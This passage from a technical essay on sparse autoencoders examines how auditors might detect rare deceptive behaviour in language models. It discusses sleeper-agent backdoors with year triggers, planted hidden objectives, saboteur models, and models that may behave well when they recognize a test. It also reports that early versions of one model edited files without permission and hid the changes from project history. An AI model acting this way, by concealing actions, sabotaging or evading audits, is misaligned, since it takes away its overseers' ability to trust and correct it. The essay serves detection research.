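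Shi and colleagues find more absorption in SAEs that are sparser or have more latents, with average rates of up to about 0.35. An SAE with too few latents has a different problem, called hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features. Whether similar features share a latent or divide the inputs therefore depends partly on how many latents are available. An SAE can also represent a family of features, such as apple, banana and pear, with a shared direction or keep its members distinct. *HiPACE* (2026) models this choice and derives a boundary between the two cases. In this model, the competition is between ways of representing the whole family rather than between individual latents.

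Jin and colleagues tested whether a different training objective could reduce absorption. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty for each latent $i$ and its nearest neighbour $j$:

$$\rho_{ij}^2\big(\lVert\mathbf{z}_i\rVert_2+\lVert\mathbf{z}_j\rVert_2\big).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two latents' decoder directions, with negative values set to zero, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations on a batch of inputs. Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one latent represents the feature on all 100, its activation vector has length 10. If two latents each represent it on 50, the lengths of their vectors add up to 14.1, although total activity is still 100. The penalty therefore discourages similar latents from splitting one feature between them.

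The comparison used SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with Batch TopK as the baseline. OrtSAE penalizes similar directions directly, and Matryoshka trains smaller groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own.

| Type of SAE | Absorption rate | Average similarity to nearest neighbour | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.33 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.10 | 4.61% |
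| C²R | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.10% |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without making reconstruction worse. Matryoshka cut it further, even though its latents were more similar to one another than those of C²R, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Absorption therefore depends strongly on how researchers train the SAE. It also varies between models, as the same baseline method had an absorption rate of 0.147 on Llama 3 8B but only 0.007 on Qwen3 8B.

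The table also includes two training methods that penalize similarity, C²R and OrtSAE. C²R reduced the average similarity between nearest neighbours by more than two thirds, while the number of dead latents rose from about 40 to about 590. OrtSAE reduced similarity by about as much, but about 3,000 of its latents were dead. At least 95% of latents stayed alive under either method, so most close neighbours seem to move apart when competition is stronger.

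## What this implies for finding rare deceptive circuits

A deceptive circuit is the part of a model that produces deliberately misleading behaviour, perhaps only in response to a rare trigger. Researchers plant such behaviour in models to test whether it can be detected. In 2024, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", including models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when the year is 2024. Whether an SAE has a latent for such a circuit depends on how rare the behaviour is and in which data it is rare.

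### Rare in training, rare in the audit, or rare in use

A behaviour that is rare in the model's training data contributes little to the gradient, so training may not allocate any capacity to it unless the loss on those few examples is very high. If the behaviour is rare only in the auditor's data, it may be well established in the model, but giving it a latent would reduce the SAE's loss only slightly, and the behaviour may never occur during the audit.

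The rarity of deception after deployment affects how long a monitor runs before it encounters a deceptive response, and how many false alarms it raises in the meantime. It doesn't affect how the network allocates capacity, because training is over by then. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 99% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. Out of a million responses, it flags 99 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so about 1% of its warnings are correct.

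The worst case for an SAE is a behaviour that is common in the model's training data but rare in the auditor's. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower dataset, can easily produce this combination. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In one version of the training, 3,000 of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behaviour. That is more than enough to affect the fine-tuning loss, but a fictitious assistant's secret loyalty would hardly ever appear in ordinary text. The model could therefore devote capacity to the behaviour while an SAE trained on ordinary text has no latent for it.

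### The worry about missing features

Chris Olah of Anthropic described the problem of missing features in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. An SAE that had found 13 million features had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features, which are correspondingly rarer.

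Olah called rare features the "dark matter" of neural networks. They might be the vast majority of features, and those below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find unless researchers can make SAEs and similar methods orders of magnitude more efficient. Making SAEs wider may not be enough, especially if most of the new latents go to common manifolds.

The estimate assumes that every coffee shop needs its own feature, but a model could identify many of them by combining features, as with the London boroughs. Olah also considered features less important if they are rare. That is reasonable for coffee shops but not for sabotage, where a single occurrence could do great harm.

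Later work suggests that rarity is only part of the problem. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, most types missed many features that were not rare. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still especially useful for discovering concepts that researchers cannot specify in advance, while simpler methods often work better for known concepts. Deception falls between these cases because auditors know the general concept but not the form it will take in a particular model.

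### How much text an audit needs

Suppose a feature has a latent that fires on one token in a billion, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it never fires in $n$ tokens is

$$\left(1-10^{-9}\right)^n\approx e^{-n/10^9}.$$

The probability that the latent never fires in an audit of 100 million tokens is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A 95% chance that it fires at least once requires about 3 billion tokens, since $e^{-3}$ is about 5%.

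One firing would rarely be enough to work out what the latent responds to, and a 95% chance of at least ten firings requires about 16 billion tokens. Firings also tend to cluster. If the latent fires on 100 tokens in a row whenever its subject comes up, the same average rate means one relevant passage per 100 billion tokens, and a 95% chance of seeing one requires about 300 billion.

By the same formula, if a latent never fires in 100 million randomly chosen tokens, auditors can rule out with 95% confidence only firing rates above about three in 100 million.

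Auditors can do much better by choosing their prompts. A coding question that gives the year as 2024 would set off the sleeper agent. But if the trigger were a password of eight random lowercase letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities to try. A model might also misbehave at random, with no trigger to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, has a section on intentionally taking actions very rarely.

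### Deception may combine common features

An auditor may not need a rare latent to find deception. To mislead someone, a model might combine an intention, a representation of what the other person believes, and a plan to conceal something. Novels, news reports and everyday conversations are full of all three. If each is present on one token in 1,000 and they are independent, they occur together on only one token in a billion. The relation between frequency and SAE size implies that an SAE with a million living latents should have a latent for each component but would have none for the combination.

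Rarity might even help to keep the components visible, though this is an inference. The sparsity penalty can favour one latent for a whole combination, as with the blue squares. But if the combination is very rare, a dedicated latent reduces activity too little for the SAE to learn one, so the SAE is more likely to represent the combination with its separate components.

Some evidence supports this view. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, power-seeking and treacherous turns (a sudden betrayal by an AI system that had seemed cooperative). Early versions of Mythos Preview are more direct evidence. The newsletter *Agentic AI* reports that they tried to hide actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. One edited files without permission and then kept the changes out of the project's history. Latents associated with concealment, strategic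 manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, as the Institute for Security and Technology also notes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The SAE therefore had relevant latents even though the behaviour was extremely rare in use.

However, searching for a combination is much harder than recognizing one after the fact, because a million latents form about $1.7\times10^{17}$ groups of three. The components also fire on innocent text, such as a story about a swindler, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. A general deception latent might not fire when a model deceives, if a more specific latent has absorbed those cases. If deception is built from common components, the main problem is to distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones.

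### SAEs in audits of planted behaviours

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test, an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained the model to exploit these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it.

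This success is weak evidence about missing latents. Marks and colleagues had also trained their SAE on the synthetic documents, so the planted subject was common in the auditors' data. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tried a harder case. It repeated a simplified version of the training on Llama 3.3 70B and used an existing SAE that had not been exposed to the documents or the retrained model.

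Methods that relied only on the model's outputs failed almost completely once the model had learned to conceal its objective. The researchers summed each latent's activation on the assistant token across all prompts in one of their training datasets and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of them fired where the model applied a bias, such as recommending films or writing numbers with unnecessary decimal places. In the original model, the same latent was polysemantic and fired mainly on text about chemistry and technology, but also on text about machine learning.

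An audit can therefore find evidence of a new behaviour even when no latent is dedicated to it. But an auditor who relied on this latent's original meaning would probably have ignored it, and the researchers had the advantage of using the model's own training prompts. They didn't run an auditing game, so they could not tell whether the latent would have led a team to the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replayed the original game with AI agents in place of human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning.

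AuditBench tested more behaviours, 14 in total, using 56 models that each had one of them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave an AI investigator different tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit overall.

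SAEs did help with some behaviours. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, adding SAEs raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE did show a relevant latent about programming competitions, but the investigator failed to follow it up.

None of the internal tools exposed models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The SAE tool used 50 generic prompts, which probably did not trigger this behaviour. When the investigator instead had the models generate possible user messages, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained.

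### Training an SAE on the right text

If a concept is too rare in ordinary text for an SAE to learn, researchers can train the SAE on text where the concept is more common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a large web collection. They then continued training an existing SAE on this text. It represented a higher proportion of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE that continued training on the whole collection.

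In the allocation models' terms, retrieval raises a feature's frequency. If the retrieved 1% of a collection contained every mention of a concept, the concept would be 100 times as frequent there as in the whole collection. By the rough relation found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE trained on the retrieved text would need a hundredth as many latents to represent the concept.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how training weights rare examples. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, they replaced the average loss with

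$$\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right).$$

A larger $t$ puts more weight on examples that the SAE represents badly. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The rare example gets 1% of the weight in the next training step with an ordinary average, but about 97% with $t=2$.

In a practical test, specialized SAEs without this change were used to remove gender information from a classifier that predicted people's professions. Accuracy for the group it classified worst increased by 12.5%. But gender is not a rare concept, and Sam Marks, who led the auditing game, pointed out that deleting gendered words also works well on this task. The method also needs a few examples to start from, so it could help investigate a suspected kind of deception, but not one that nobody has thought of.

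### Methods that need no dedicated latent

Auditors can also avoid the SAE's allocation problem by using other methods.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples of the concept | Deception that looks different inside the model |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model | Behaviour that the earlier version already had |
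| Behavioural audit | Prompts that bring out the behaviour | Untested triggers, and models that behave well because they recognize a test |

A linear probe gives each activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ a score $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. In a simple version, $\mathbf{d}$ is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. Researchers choose the concept the probe detects, so it does not have to compete with more common concepts for a latent.

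Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, compared probes with SAE latents for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent did worse, though training the SAE further on the model's own chats narrowed the gap. Probes that used at least five latents came close but transferred less well to the new data.

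The information was therefore in the model, but no latent captured it equally well. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a single concept of harmful intent or the probe was combining many concepts. Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not make probes transfer better, so the experiment was not a good test of whether SAEs find all of a model's concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found no overall advantage for SAE-based probes across 113 classification tasks, even when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.

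Probes also worked surprisingly well on sleeper agents. Anthropic calculated one from two short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe read the last token of a prompt, before the model had written any code, and distinguished prompts that would trigger the planted flaws from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. It could not distinguish them in the same model without the sleeper-agent training.

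However, the signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and in some layers the trigger was the main source of variation among activations on coding questions. Anthropic suspects that planting the behaviour may have made the signal so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that these models may be too simple a test. It studied more realistic behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999.

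The choice of training examples can still make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes meant to read the correct answer from a model's activations. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, its answer always matches the correct one, so a probe may learn to read either. When the model answered falsely, probes trained this way scored close to zero in the final layer, which means they were almost perfectly wrong. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive cases had an AUROC of 1.000.

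Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. That choice used the test results, so an auditor would probably gain less than 0.108. But *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that probes transferred better between datasets when they used only a few general directions that distinguish the roles a model can play. This fits the idea that different kinds of deception share components.

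Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning avoids the problem of common features in another way. If researchers give both versions the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, features that fine-tuning did not change cancel out, however common they are. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such differences to infer what a model's fine-tuning was about, and was significantly more accurate than agents that could only prompt the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a similar comparison between stages of training. But narrow fine-tuning changes only a small set of representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find this way than behaviours that develop gradually over long and varied training.

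Behavioural audits do not examine the model's internals. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then correctly classified all five models within two hours.

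The automated auditor's report and average scores alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence of sabotage by the other two, but the averages didn't show it. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection.

A model that sabotages more carefully might behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how often transcripts of automated audits seemed more realistic than transcripts of real use. In audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, the rate was only 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate to 32.8%.

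Monitoring real use avoids this problem but depends on recognizing deception. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. Even with a perfect detector, finding no cases in a million independent completions would rule out only rates above about three in a million.

### What an absent latent shows

If an SAE has no latent for a behaviour, this is evidence that the model has no feature for it, and the evidence is stronger the more often the SAE finds features of similar frequency. Suppose the SAE finds a share $r$ of those features and never has a latent for a feature the model lacks. Then finding no latent multiplies the odds that the feature exists by $1-r$.

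Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a feature for sabotage. If the SAE finds 60% of comparable features, as the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet did with London boroughs, then finding no latent for sabotage lowers the probability to about 4%. If the SAE finds only 9% of comparable features, the probability falls from 10% to about 9%. For the rarest features in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the recovery rate was zero, so an absent latent would provide no evidence.

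This calculation applies only to a dedicated feature. The model could still produce the behaviour by combining common features, or by using a feature whose latent has an unrelated label, as in the replication of the auditing game. Before concluding that a latent is absent, auditors also need to rule out that it exists but didn't activate on their test prompts.

To estimate $r$ for deception, researchers could plant harmless behaviours at several known frequencies in the training data of a model and its SAE, and count how many behaviours get a latent. They would vary the frequencies in the model's data and the SAE's data separately. The audits of planted behaviours come close to this, but none varied frequency systematically.
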